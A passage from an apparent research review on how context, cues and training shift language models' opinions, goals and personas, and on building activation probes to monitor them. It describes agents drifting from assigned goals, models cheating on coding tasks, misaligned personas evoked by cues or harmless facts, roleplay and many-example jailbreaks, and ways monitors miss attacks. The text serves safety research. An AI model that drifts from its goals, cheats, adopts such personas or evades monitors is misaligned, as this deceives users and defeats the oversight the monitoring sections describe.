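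Researchers could combine the methods by running the chakras conversation, then challenging the model on its claims and asking further questions whose answers depend on them. If the model dropped the claims as readily as "Darwin" drops the aether, that would support the view that it was playing a role. If it defended them and reasoned from them, it would have something closer to a changed belief, at least while the context lasted.

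### Stated opinions and actions after long tasks

Changes in a model's outputs are easier to measure than changes in its representations. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after a long task. In some tasks, another model debated moral dilemmas and safety questions with the tested model or tried to change its position on them. In others, the tested model read political texts or researched political topics on the web, and nobody tried to persuade it. They recorded both the model's stated opinion and a choice of action that implied an opinion, such as which tool it used to complete a task.

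The table gives the percentage of opinions that changed, followed by the percentage of actions:

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |

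A model's stated opinions and actions do not always change together. After a debate, Claude changed more of its actions than its stated opinions, while GPT-5 did the opposite. Asking a model only for its opinion could therefore miss a change in what it does.

The figures for reading and research are harder to interpret because they count changes in every direction. Claude changed 18.4% of its stated opinions after reading, but its net movement towards the text's politics was only about 4.5 percentage points, for conservative and progressive texts alike, so many of the changes must have cancelled out. Some may be ordinary variation between runs. Asking the same questions after unrelated text of equal length would have revealed this.

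A changed opinion is not necessarily a fault. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026), a study of how well models keep track of their users' opinions, distinguishes revision in response to evidence from drift caused by repeated nudging. The same distinction applies to a model's own opinions, but we can't tell the two apart just by counting changed answers.

Geng and colleagues also varied the amount of context. Over two to ten rounds of persuasion, the stated opinions of GPT-5 and Claude changed early and then levelled off, while their actions kept changing. For reading, the researchers compared texts of 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens. Longer conservative texts generally produced larger shifts, while progressive texts tended to have their effect early or not at all. The models' opinions were mostly progressive to begin with, so they had more room to become conservative.

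To find out which parts of a text mattered, the researchers picked out the sentences most similar in meaning to each survey topic. They then either masked these sentences or gave the model only these sentences to read. The results for Grok 4 do not clearly support their conclusion that the shifts come more from a text's overall framing than from specific relevant information. Grok changed its opinion in 90% of cases after reading conservative texts with the 200 most relevant sentences masked, but it also did so in 76.7% of cases after reading only the ten most relevant sentences, and in 90% after reading only the 50 most relevant.

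A simpler explanation is that a political book is repetitive, so almost any sizeable part of it conveys the same slant. Each percentage is based on only about 30 comparisons, and DeepSeek shifted much less in every version. For Grok, though, a few dozen well-chosen sentences had about as much effect as far longer texts, so length alone probably doesn't explain the effect.

### Earlier verdicts and the flat curve

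Companies often use models to judge many items in a row, such as code submissions or user comments, and doing this in a single conversation is cheaper. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether earlier verdicts affect the next one. Twelve models judged code, forum comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgements. The earlier verdicts were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.

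In 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history, the most common verdict differed from the one in a fresh conversation. The effect was about twice as strong on items where a model's answers already varied as on items where it always gave the same answer.

The shift did not grow with the number of earlier judgements. The rank correlation between the two was −0.001, and it was also close to zero for mostly-"no" and mostly-"yes" histories separately. Temkit did not test fewer than five judgements, so the effect may be complete after one or build up over the first few. However, when Temkit recorded the probability of "yes" directly, that probability kept changing between 5 and 50 judgements in Llama 3.2 3B, by 0.04 or 0.13 depending on the history, though most of the change came within the first five.

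Temkit's conclusion that history mostly pulls verdicts towards "no" is much less secure. The paper's formula measures the effect of a mostly-"no" history as the change in the share of "no" answers, so the result of −0.113 should mean fewer "no" answers, but Temkit reads the minus sign as a pull towards "no". The direct probability measurements agree with the formula. In both models tested this way, every history made "yes" more likely, whichever verdict it mostly contained. Judging other items may therefore make the models more lenient, rather than making them conform to their earlier verdicts.

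If the presence of earlier judgements matters more than their direction, a model may need only a few of them to show the full effect, which would also make the flat curve less surprising.

To separate the effect of length from that of content, Temkit replaced the 50 earlier judgements with 50 ordinary questions and answers, such as the capital of France, before asking two models to judge code. The shift fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in GPT-4.1 Nano, which is within chance, and from 0.45 to 0.18 in Llama. Most of the effect therefore depends on the earlier judgements, but in Llama a long conversation has some effect even when the earlier turns contain no judgements.

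Temkit also reports that five biased "no" verdicts had the same effect whether they came at the start of a 50-turn conversation, at the end or spread throughout it, with shifts between 0.36 and 0.39. But the other 45 turns were evenly split judgements, and an evenly split history by itself shifted the same two models by 0.30 and 0.45, an average of 0.375. Position may therefore have made no difference because the five biased verdicts added nothing to the shift.

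### Goal drift in agents

An agent's context fills with its own actions, and these can start to compete with its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this in a simulated investment firm. The instructions gave the agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. In some runs, it first had to pursue profit as a means to that goal, then switch to the goal itself when the firm's assets reached a certain value.

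The researchers measured goal drift by comparing how the agent used its budget with how it did so in an undisturbed run:

drift = share of budget spent on the goal in the undisturbed run − share in the test run

If the agent puts 80% of its budget into suitable stocks in the undisturbed run and 60% in the test run, its drift is 0.2. A negative result counts as zero. A second score measures whether the agent fails to sell the profitable but polluting stocks it bought earlier.

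The experiment tested four models that are now old. The longer the agents had pursued profit, the more they drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only slightly after 64 rounds, or more than 90,000 tokens, and only by failing to sell.

The researchers tested whether distance from the instructions caused the drift by replacing the profit phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token. Most of the drift disappeared. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's earlier actions with random strings. Drift increased with the number of these examples, which suggests that agents continue the pattern of their own past behaviour. Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that copies random strings also cannot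 trade, so it gets a high drift score without having adopted another goal.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent's goal was to maximise profit, but it received emails and news reports in favour of reducing emissions. Over 30 rounds, every model except GPT-4o mini stuck to its goal almost perfectly.

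The researchers then took a 30-round run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and let each newer model continue it for ten rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further from the goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning typically recognised the correct goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. In a harder version where the goal changed partway through, the inherited drift was worse after a 32-round first phase than after a 16-round one, and only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered after the longer phase.

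This comparison separates the effect of content from the effect of length well, because models kept pursuing their goal after thirty rounds of their own sound decisions but often drifted after thirty rounds of another model's poor ones. However, the model that took over also inherited a portfolio full of the wrong stocks. Some models put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the old ones, which may reflect a poor understanding of the task more than a changed goal. GPT-5-mini drifted too when the instructions did not explicitly state that the budget included stocks already held.

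The effect also depends on the task. Menon and colleagues built a second simulation in which an agent ranks patients in an emergency room and is told to put insured patients first. All the models recovered from an inherited history there except Qwen3-235B and, in one version, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers think this is because sorting a queue is simpler than trading, though the inherited histories also differed in length.

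### How steady evidence can produce a sharp change

Sometimes a model's behaviour changes little over many examples and then changes quickly. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) explain this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. They gave models up to 128 "would you say this?" questions with answers that fit a certain persona, such as a psychopathic one, and measured how likely the model was to answer the next question as that persona would.

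In their account, the model weighs two hypotheses about who is answering, the persona or someone else. If p is the probability of the persona, its odds are p / (1 − p). Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a factor for each piece of evidence. Taking logarithms turns this into addition, so each example adds to the log-odds. Since later examples turn out to count for less than earlier ones, the total grows as a power of the number of examples, N, instead of in proportion to it:

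ln[p / (1 − p)] = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

Here b is the log-odds before any examples, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α determines how quickly further examples lose value. The last term is the effect of steering towards the persona with strength m. The persona becomes the more likely hypothesis when the log-odds pass zero, which happens at

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, and nobody steers the model. The log-odds are then −6 + √N, and the crossover comes at 6² = 36 examples:

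| Examples | Log-odds | Probability of answering as the persona |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 4 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | −2 | 11.9% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% |
| 64 | 2 | 88.1% |
| 100 | 4 | 98.2% |

The first 16 examples add 4 to the log-odds, and the next 48 add another 4. But the first 16 raise the probability by only about 12 percentage points, while the next 48 raise it by 76. A tester who stopped after four examples would see almost no effect, although those four would already provide a third of the evidence needed for the crossover.

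Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds moves the crossover, where the probability reaches 50%, from 36 examples to 16. It raises the probability from 1.8% to 11.9% after four examples, and from 50% to 88.1% after 36. The same small amount of steering can therefore seem harmless early in a conversation and have a large effect later.

The formula fits the data closely. For Llama 3.1 8B, its predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98, averaged over five personas. These predictions were for steering strengths left out of the fitting, so they do not show that the formula could forecast a change at untested context lengths. Bigelow and colleagues also used only models of at most nine billion parameters and contexts in which every example pointed the same way. The change is fast but smooth, and nothing in the formula requires the model to switch between two separate internal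 states.

The formula's "belief" is a probability about who is answering, so the formula is compatible with the role reading of the chakras conversation. The model's answers reversed after far fewer turns in that conversation than with the persona examples, but each turn contained many sentences and may have carried more evidence. With γ = 3 in the example above, the crossover would come after four turns. But choosing γ after seeing the reversal could fit almost any speed, so a real test would have to estimate γ from the early turns and predict when the reversal comes.

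Temkit argues that the flat curve for earlier verdicts rules out gradual Bayesian updating. With α = 0.5, 50 examples should carry about three times as much evidence as five. But a persona example shows the model giving an answer it would not normally give, whereas Temkit built the histories from clear-cut items. A run of "no" verdicts on obviously bad code is little evidence of an unusually strict judge, so the Bayesian account could predict a small effect that barely grows. The experiment could be repeated with histories of plainly wrong verdicts. If the Bayesian account is right, the shift should then grow with each verdict added.

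## Cues, examples and hostile text that switch behaviour

A short cue can change a model's behaviour as much as a long conversation can. In some experiments, a request to format an answer like computer code, or a handful of facts about a historical figure, made a model answer unrelated questions differently. Researchers often changed only the cue, so they could attribute the difference to it. But many recorded only the model's answers, so they couldn't tell whether its activations had switched as well.

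### Emergent misalignment and the persona behind it

Some cues work only because of earlier training. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o trained to give wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user asked it for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. Training on insecure code or bad medical advice produces the same emergent misalignment.

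OpenAI compared SAE features before and after such training to see what changed inside the model. One feature's activity rose notably more after training on wrong answers than after training on correct ones. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains, so the researchers named it the "misaligned persona" feature. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, though some were incoherent. Steering away from it almost eliminated misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, but was less effective in one trained on wrong legal information. The feature therefore helps cause the misalignment, but it may not be the only cause.

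After further training on only 120 examples of secure code, the insecure-code model's misalignment score on ordinary questions fell to zero, though the model may still be misaligned in ways those questions don't detect.

### Models that pass ordinary tests

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested three ways to prevent or repair emergent misalignment. The first two are mixing the bad training data with good data and training the model on good data afterwards. The third, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the bad training examples that asks for the bad behaviour or makes it acceptable. Training then pushes the model less towards bad behaviour in general. The developer leaves the instruction out after training.

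The researchers asked each model eight open-ended questions, 100 times each, and almost all the models did well. They then added cues that resembled the bad training data:

| Model and training | Cue | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, recipes of which 20% were poisonous, all of them for fish | A question about the sea or fishing | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions |
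| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | An instruction to answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | The same instruction | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | The same instruction | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | A note that the answer is for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

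The cues alone do not cause misalignment. GPT-4o without the extra training gave no misaligned answers when told to reply as a Python string, and a model trained on secure code gave almost none when told the answer was for a class. With the cue, the misaligned models also did more than repeat what they had learned. For example, the model trained to write insecure code for teaching expressed sexist views when the question mentioned a class.

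Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit bad training data either by changing its general tendencies or by learning a tendency tied to features of the data, such as code templates. Training on good data corrects the general change by making the model behave well in ordinary chat. But few of the good examples resemble the bad data, so the tendency tied to those features can survive. Ordinary tests miss it because they also resemble ordinary chat.

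The three interventions failed to different degrees. After good data was mixed in, the model still had a high rate of misalignment under the cue, and in GPT-4o this rate rose only slightly when the share of insecure code went from 20% to 90%. Training on good data afterwards worked much better. A rate of 0.41% is about ten misaligned answers in 2,400 (eight questions, 100 answers each, three training runs), which is weak evidence of a lasting problem. The researchers cite better evidence from a more realistic case, in which Anthropic gave safety training to a model that had learned to cheat on its tasks. The misalignment disappeared from chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model worked as an agent.

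### Triggers that are hard to predict

After inoculation prompting, even harmless instructions can bring the bad behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction that described it as malicious and evil. After this training, instructions to be truth-seeking, or direct and honest, made it give misaligned answers, but they did not have this effect on the original model.

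In another test, they trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions and answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers when a question included that instruction. Training with an inoculation prompt about playing an unexpected character reduced this to at most 1% in seven of ten runs. But when they restored the prompt, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Prompts with the opposite meaning also restored the Hitler persona in many cases.

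These rates depend heavily on chance and on the wording of the inoculation prompt. For one harmless prompt, the rate was 0% in some training runs and 90% in others. With a different inoculation prompt, the Hitler persona returned only when the later prompt was very similar to the inoculation prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the same unpredictability for a method that ties bad behaviour to an invented word. Prompts that negated the instruction or replaced the word with English synonyms often still triggered the behaviour, but how strongly they did so varied widely between training runs.

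Two changes to the training data reduced the problem. The first was to train GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers that it had written itself. The original inoculation prompt then triggered misalignment in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. The harmless and opposite prompts triggered none. The second was to add the reasoning behind each wrong answer, which lowered the rate in DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4% to 3.1%. The rate still fell to 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept only the answers that came from it, so the reasoning text accounts for only a small part of the improvement.

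### What effective triggers have in common

A model's activations might predict which prompts will bring back misaligned behaviour, even if the prompts' wording does not. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two Qwen2.5 models trained on five sets of bad advice, each with the same inoculation prompt. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt restored.

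The researchers then tried other system prompts. For each one, they recorded the activations at the last token before the model's answer and measured their cosine similarity to the average activations on the training examples. Prompts with more similar activations tended to produce more misaligned answers, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one. Similarity in the meaning of the text, measured by a separate embedding model, correlated less strongly with misaligned answers, at 0.67 and 0.51.

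A repeat of the test used a harmless behaviour, writing in capital letters. Activations again predicted which prompts worked, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.92, but the correlations for text similarity were slightly negative. One likely reason is that an instruction to avoid capitals shares most of its words with an instruction to use them.

This does not show that the state causes the behaviour. Just before a model answers, its activations already contain information about the words it is about to write, so two prompts that both lead to capitals should produce similar activations at that point, whatever the cause. This is a serious concern for the capitals test, where the layers that predicted best were close to the output. For misalignment, the best layers were nearer the middle of the network, so the measure probably reflects more than the next word. Kwon and colleagues did not change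 the activations to see whether the behaviour would stop.

### Personas from harmless facts

Cues can also work without any special training. In February 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues put short questions and answers about Hitler's life into the prompt, without naming him. Each fact, such as his birthplace near the German border, was harmless. The researchers then asked the model for its name and family details and, in separate conversations, asked unrelated questions about its values.

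Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler about half the time after six facts and almost always after 15. Its average alignment score, on a 0–100 scale, fell from about 92 to 53 on five of the unrelated questions. On a broader set of 38 questions it fell only from 91 to 74, partly because many of them had little to do with the persona. GPT-4.1 identified as Hitler in up to 90% of answers, but its alignment score stayed between 70 and 80, so a model can take on a character's name without adopting much of his outlook. Qwen3-Next 80B was less sensitive than Llama, and GPT-OSS-120B was the most resistant.

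Hitler seems to be an unusually easy character to evoke. Sturgeon and colleagues used the same method and the same Llama model with their 15 historical characters, and on average the model adopted the identity much more slowly:

| Facts in the prompt | Answers that adopt the identity |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 25.1% |
| 20 | 46.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% |

The averages hide large differences. More famous characters reached 80–100%, while some obscure ones stayed at zero.

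The method failed on three other datasets. When researchers fine-tune a model on old-fashioned bird names, it starts to behave like someone from the nineteenth century, but up to 90 examples of bird names in the prompt had essentially no such effect. Examples about German cities and Israeli dishes also had essentially no effect. Berczi and colleagues think the method works only if the examples point to a character the model knows well from its training data. This fits the Bayesian account of persona examples, whose formula also fits their Hitler curve.

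A persona's fame alone does not predict which model is vulnerable, though. GPT-4.1 resisted the Hitler persona better than Llama did, but a single example made it answer as the murderous version of the Terminator character 44% of the time. Llama reached only about 30% after 32 examples.

The researchers also switched the model's behaviour using only the prompt. They put formatting tags around the facts about Hitler and mixed in an equal number of untagged answers from an ordinary AI assistant. Llama answered as Hitler almost every time when the next question had tags, and stayed closer to the normal assistant when it didn't. Tagging the assistant's answers instead reversed the effect. Because the examples were the same whether or not the final question had tags, this experiment isolates the effect of a single small cue better than most.

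Examples in the prompt can also weaken a persona learned in fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts, then filled its context with ordinary assistant answers. This recovered 68% of the lost alignment in a model fine-tuned for two passes through the data, but only 14% in one fine-tuned for five.

One model was fine-tuned to adopt a Hitler persona only when it saw certain tags. Example assistant answers with the tags lowered the rate at which it adopted the persona from 60% to zero, while examples without them raised it to 72%. Berczi and colleagues conclude that untagged examples can strengthen the hidden persona. But if each rate comes from 100 answers, as in their main tests, the 12-point rise could easily be chance.

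They measured only answers and left activations for later work. In the related experiment by Sturgeon and colleagues, a truth probe changed little when the model adopted a character. The persona may still have changed other activations, but no one has measured a persona direction as the facts accumulate.

### Hostile text

Attackers use similar methods on purpose. In a persona-based attack, they ask the model to play a character or act out a scenario where it would not refuse. In a many-example attack, they fill the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. Like the harmless facts about Hitler, these prompts suggest that a different kind of speaker should give the next answer.

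How a prompt presents examples can matter more than how harmful they are. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports. They presented the advice either as an assistant's earlier answers or as documents to consult, then asked a broad set of other questions. The model gave almost no misaligned replies when the advice appeared as documents, but the rate was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when it appeared as earlier answers. Safe advice never led to misaligned replies, even when the prompt asked the model to continue in the same style.

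Adding examples did not always strengthen the effect. With financial advice, the rate of misaligned replies fell from 41% after two examples to 8% after 64, while refusals became more common. Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples for this test, so the content of the later examples may explain the fall. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller effect than Gemini, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. In Gemini, a system message that labelled the hostile text as untrusted evidence eliminated misaligned replies in every condition tested.

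The researchers looked for an internal cause in a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20B. They found a direction that tracked the combination of harmful advice and a request to continue it more strongly than any of 100 random directions did. Steering gave no evidence that this direction caused the behaviour. Subtracting it lowered the misalignment rate from 20.3% to between 12.5% and 18.8%, but directions for unrelated features had similar effects, and adding the original direction also lowered the rate.

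The causal evidence is better for persona-based attacks. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) found that models still registered the request as harmful but had a weaker refusal signal where the answer begins. Reversing selected internal changes restored refusal. *HARC* (2026) reports that, among other attacks, one type weakens only the refusal signal, another makes the request register as harmless, and a third weakens both the harmfulness and refusal signals. A monitor that checks only one of these signals would therefore miss some attacks.

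A prompt can also activate the "misaligned persona" feature, which bad training strengthens in emergent misalignment. OpenAI found that, in the version of GPT-4o used for ChatGPT, this feature was most active on attacks that ask the model to play an abnormal character.

### A model of switching between regimes

Comparing a prompt with and without a cue does not show how a state changes from one sentence to the next. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, model that process directly. They record the final-layer activations, h_t, at the end of each sentence t in a model's reasoning. They assume that the model is always in one of a few hidden regimes, z, and that each regime has its own rule for the next step:

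h_{t+1} = h_t + V(M_z Vᵀh_t + b_z) + ε_t

V contains the 40 directions along which the activations vary most, and Vᵀh_t gives the position along them. The matrix M_z and the vector b_z determine where the regime pulls that position. The last term, ε_t, is random noise. A separate table gives the probability of moving from each regime to each of the others after a sentence.

Suppose there is only one direction, where 0 means rejecting a false claim and 1 means accepting it. M is −0.5 in both regimes, so each step halves the model's position and then adds b, which is 0 in the factual regime and 0.5 in the misinformation regime. Ignoring noise, a model at 0.1 in the factual regime moves to 0.05 and then 0.025. If it switches to the misinformation regime at 0.1, it moves to 0.55, 0.775 and 0.89. A change of regime can therefore reverse the model's position within a few sentences, even though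 the rule within each regime is fixed.

On reasoning from eight language models, a version with four regimes explained about 68% of the variation in the next state, while a single linear rule explained 51%. The researchers then tested Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B on twelve misinformation themes. Each run had about 50 sentences, and in some runs hostile prompts pushed the model towards a false claim. After each sentence, they measured how likely the model was to call the claim true rather than false. Most scores were near 0 or 1, so the researchers fitted three regimes: factual, uncertain and misinformed.

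Hostile prompts made the language model much more likely to enter the misinformed regime, which moved the activations towards stronger acceptance. The fitted switching model correctly predicted whether the language model would accept the claim in 88% of runs for Llama and 85% for Gemma. It does better than a single linear rule, but it is unclear by how much, because the paper gives conflicting figures for simpler methods. The linear rule explains about 45% of the variation in the next state according to the text, but 33–35% according to the table.

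Scores near 0 and 1 do not prove that there are separate regimes, because evidence that accumulates smoothly, as in the Bayesian account, could produce the same pattern. The score is a probability, so it lies between 0.2 and 0.8 only when the log-odds are between about −1.4 and 1.4. If the log-odds were spread evenly from −10 to 10, only about 14% of scores would fall between 0.2 and 0.8.

To reproduce the sudden changes, Carson and Reisizadeh added pushes to the simulated runs, with sizes estimated from the real hostile runs. The simulation shows how a state might develop after a push, but it does not predict which text will cause one. The fitted rules also transfer poorly between models. Rules learned from Llama-2-70B on maths problems explained 73% of the variation in Llama on those problems, but only 48% in Mistral-7B. The researchers did not steer either model to test whether the regimes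 cause its answers.

### Which cases show an internal switch

The evidence for a change in the answers is much stronger than the evidence for a switch inside the model:

| Case | Evidence from activations | Effect of changing the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional misalignment | Stronger triggers bring Qwen closer to its state in training | No test |
| Personas from harmless facts | A truth probe changes little | No test |
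| Harmful examples | A direction tracks the combination of content and framing | No specific effect |
| Persona-based attacks | The refusal signal weakens where the answer begins | Reversing selected changes restores refusal |
| Belief shifts under hostile prompts | A model with several regimes fits better than a single rule | No test |

Persona-based attacks are the only case with both a measured internal change and an intervention that reverses the behaviour. OpenAI's steering results also show that a persona feature can cause misalignment, but the tested models were misaligned on ordinary questions. Nobody has shown that the same feature switches on and off with the cue in a conditionally misaligned model.

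Even the result for persona-based attacks shows only a difference between two prompts, which a gradual change could produce as easily as a jump. The tagged facts about Hitler would allow a stricter test. Researchers could add the facts one at a time and record the model's activations for the same question with and without tags. If the model jumps between two states, the activations should form two separate groups, with few in between, even when the model is equally likely to answer as either character. A gradual change should produce intermediate activations. Researchers could then subtract the difference between the groups from the activations in the tagged runs to test whether the model's answers depend on that difference.

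## Detecting a state from activations

A monitor is a program that reads a model's activations while the model runs and raises an alarm when they match a state its builders chose to look for. It takes the same kind of readings that researchers take in experiments, but under harder conditions. The incoming transcripts are unlabelled, the state may occur in very few of them, and many will look unlike anything the builders collected.

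*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process of building probes at Google DeepMind to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. A monitor for desperation or persona drift needs the same steps, although these states may develop as the model works, whereas a cyberattack request is already in the prompt.

### Examples and the probe

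The examples used to train a probe determine what it detects. Suppose a developer wants to detect desperation in a coding agent. Stories about desperate characters are easy to collect, but a probe trained on them may also respond to a desperate user. The developer could instead sort real transcripts by whether the agent later cheated, but the probe may then detect anything that predicts cheating, such as the type of task. Injecting the state into the model makes the labels certain, though an injected state may differ from one that arises on its own.

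The two groups of examples should differ in the state and in as little else as possible. For example, defensive security work shares much of its vocabulary with attacks, so Kramár and colleagues include "hard negatives", harmless requests that closely resemble attacks. They also reserve some kinds of text, including long prompts and jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), for the final test.

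A common way to fit the probe is logistic regression. It gives each activation h a score and turns the score into a number between 0 and 1:

s = w · h + b,  p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Training adjusts the direction w and the constant b so that p is close to 1 when the state is present and close to 0 otherwise. It penalizes confident mistakes the most. For example, a score of 2 gives p = 0.88, and the penalty is −ln 0.88, or about 0.13, if the state was present and −ln 0.12, or about 2.1, if it was not.

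### Layers and token positions

Kramár and colleagues read a single layer near the middle of the model. The choice of layer matters. In Gemma, for example, the pleasantness axis almost vanished from one layer to the next. Ferrara used probes to identify which direction, if any, he had injected into a model. At the last layer, the probes averaged 99.5% accuracy across the conditions in Llama-3.1-8B but only 84% in Qwen2.5-7B, where an earlier layer gave 97–98%.

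The token positions a probe reads determine how early it can raise an alarm and what it can detect. The Gemini probes read only the prompt, so they can flag a state before the model answers, but they cannot detect one that develops during the answer. In the Gemma blackmail study, the model's choice could be detected only towards the end of its reasoning. A monitor for an agent therefore also has to read the tokens the agent writes.

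### Combining scores over tokens

A probe produces a score for every token, and the monitor has to combine them. The simplest way is to average them. Another is to keep a moving average m, which starts at zero and updates at each token j, and use its highest value:

m_j = α s_j + (1 − α) m_(j−1)

A monitor can also average each run of, say, ten consecutive tokens and use the highest of these averages. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens that score 0, except for either a ten-token passage or one stray token that scores 5:

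| Combined score | Ten tokens in a row score 5 | One token scores 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the text | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Highest single token | 5 | 5 |
| Highest moving average, α = 0.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Highest ten-token average | 5 | 0.5 |

Averaging scores over the whole text hides a short episode. Taking the highest token score preserves the episode, but a single stray token produces an equally high score. With a threshold of 3, both the moving average and the ten-token average detect the passage but not the stray token.

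If a method compares the maximum score across tokens with a fixed threshold, longer texts produce more false positives. Suppose each token independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding the threshold by accident. A harmless text of 1,000 tokens is then flagged about 1% of the time, and a harmless session of 100,000 tokens 63% of the time, so a threshold that suits short chats may be useless for long agent sessions.

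Kramár and colleagues found that existing probes had serious trouble moving from short to long texts. One earlier design, which learns how much weight to give each token, raised too many false alarms on long texts. Their new designs, which use the highest token score or the highest average score over a short window, worked better on long texts without being trained on any. Training on long texts would have cost over ten times as much for similar results. The new probes still needed varied training data and did little to stop attackers who adapted their prompts to the monitor.

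### Setting the threshold and responding to an alarm

A lower threshold catches more real cases but also raises more false alarms. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of missed cases and false alarms on a separate set of examples. They give the greatest weight to false alarms from ordinary harmless use.

They also describe a cascade with two thresholds. The monitor lets a request through if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and otherwise has a language model read the request and decide. Sending 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, though the uncertainty was large. The probe uses less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of a language model, because the monitored model has already computed the activations. For a residual stream of 5,000 numbers,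 a linear probe needs about 5,000 multiplications per token, while a large model needs billions.

The same text can also produce slightly different activations depending on how many requests a server processes together and how precisely it stores numbers. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes under one configuration and tested them under others. When the probes read the prompt, only 0.076% of verdicts changed, about equally in both directions. That is negligible for most purposes, but a monitor designed to raise false alarms on only 0.1% of transcripts could flag a noticeably different set, even if the total stays the same.

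### When a probe recognises the condition instead of the state

A probe can score well in testing without detecting the state. *Emotion steering moves cheat* tried to predict from the last token of the prompt whether Gemma-2-2B, which had not been trained to cheat, would cheat on its coding problem. The data came from 17 conditions that combined three ways of cheating with different emotional steering.

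The probes had an AUROC of 0.80–0.90 on test runs from the same conditions as the training runs. On runs from a condition left out of training, the AUROC was 0.49–0.52, which is chance. Cheating rates ranged from 0% to 56% across conditions, so a probe could do well on the first test by detecting the condition and giving every run in it the same score.

At the published cheating rates, though, a probe based on the condition alone would reach an AUC of only about 0.75, so this shortcut can explain much of the apparent success but not all of it. The failure on new conditions is also less conclusive than it looks, because a probe has little chance to learn what cheating has in common across only 17 conditions. The experimenter concludes that the decision to cheat forms while the model is writing. A direction fitted to the answers supports this, as its reading peaked about halfway through the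 cheating answers and stayed flat in the honest ones. By then, however, the reading may have reflected the cheating code that the model was producing.

Some probes still work in new settings. *Legible Failures* (2026) studies errors in which a model attaches a fact from its context to the wrong entity. The researchers fitted probes once, froze them, and tested them with new vocabulary, new surrounding prose or a new amount of distracting material. With any one of these changes, the probes detected the errors better than the model's own confidence did in all six models. With two changes at once, they did so in five of the six. To find out whether a probe works in new settings, a developer has to keep whole kinds of context out of the training data, such as one type of task or every long session, and test the probe on those. A random split puts similar transcripts in both the training and test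 sets, which hides failures in new settings.

### When a direction changes its meaning

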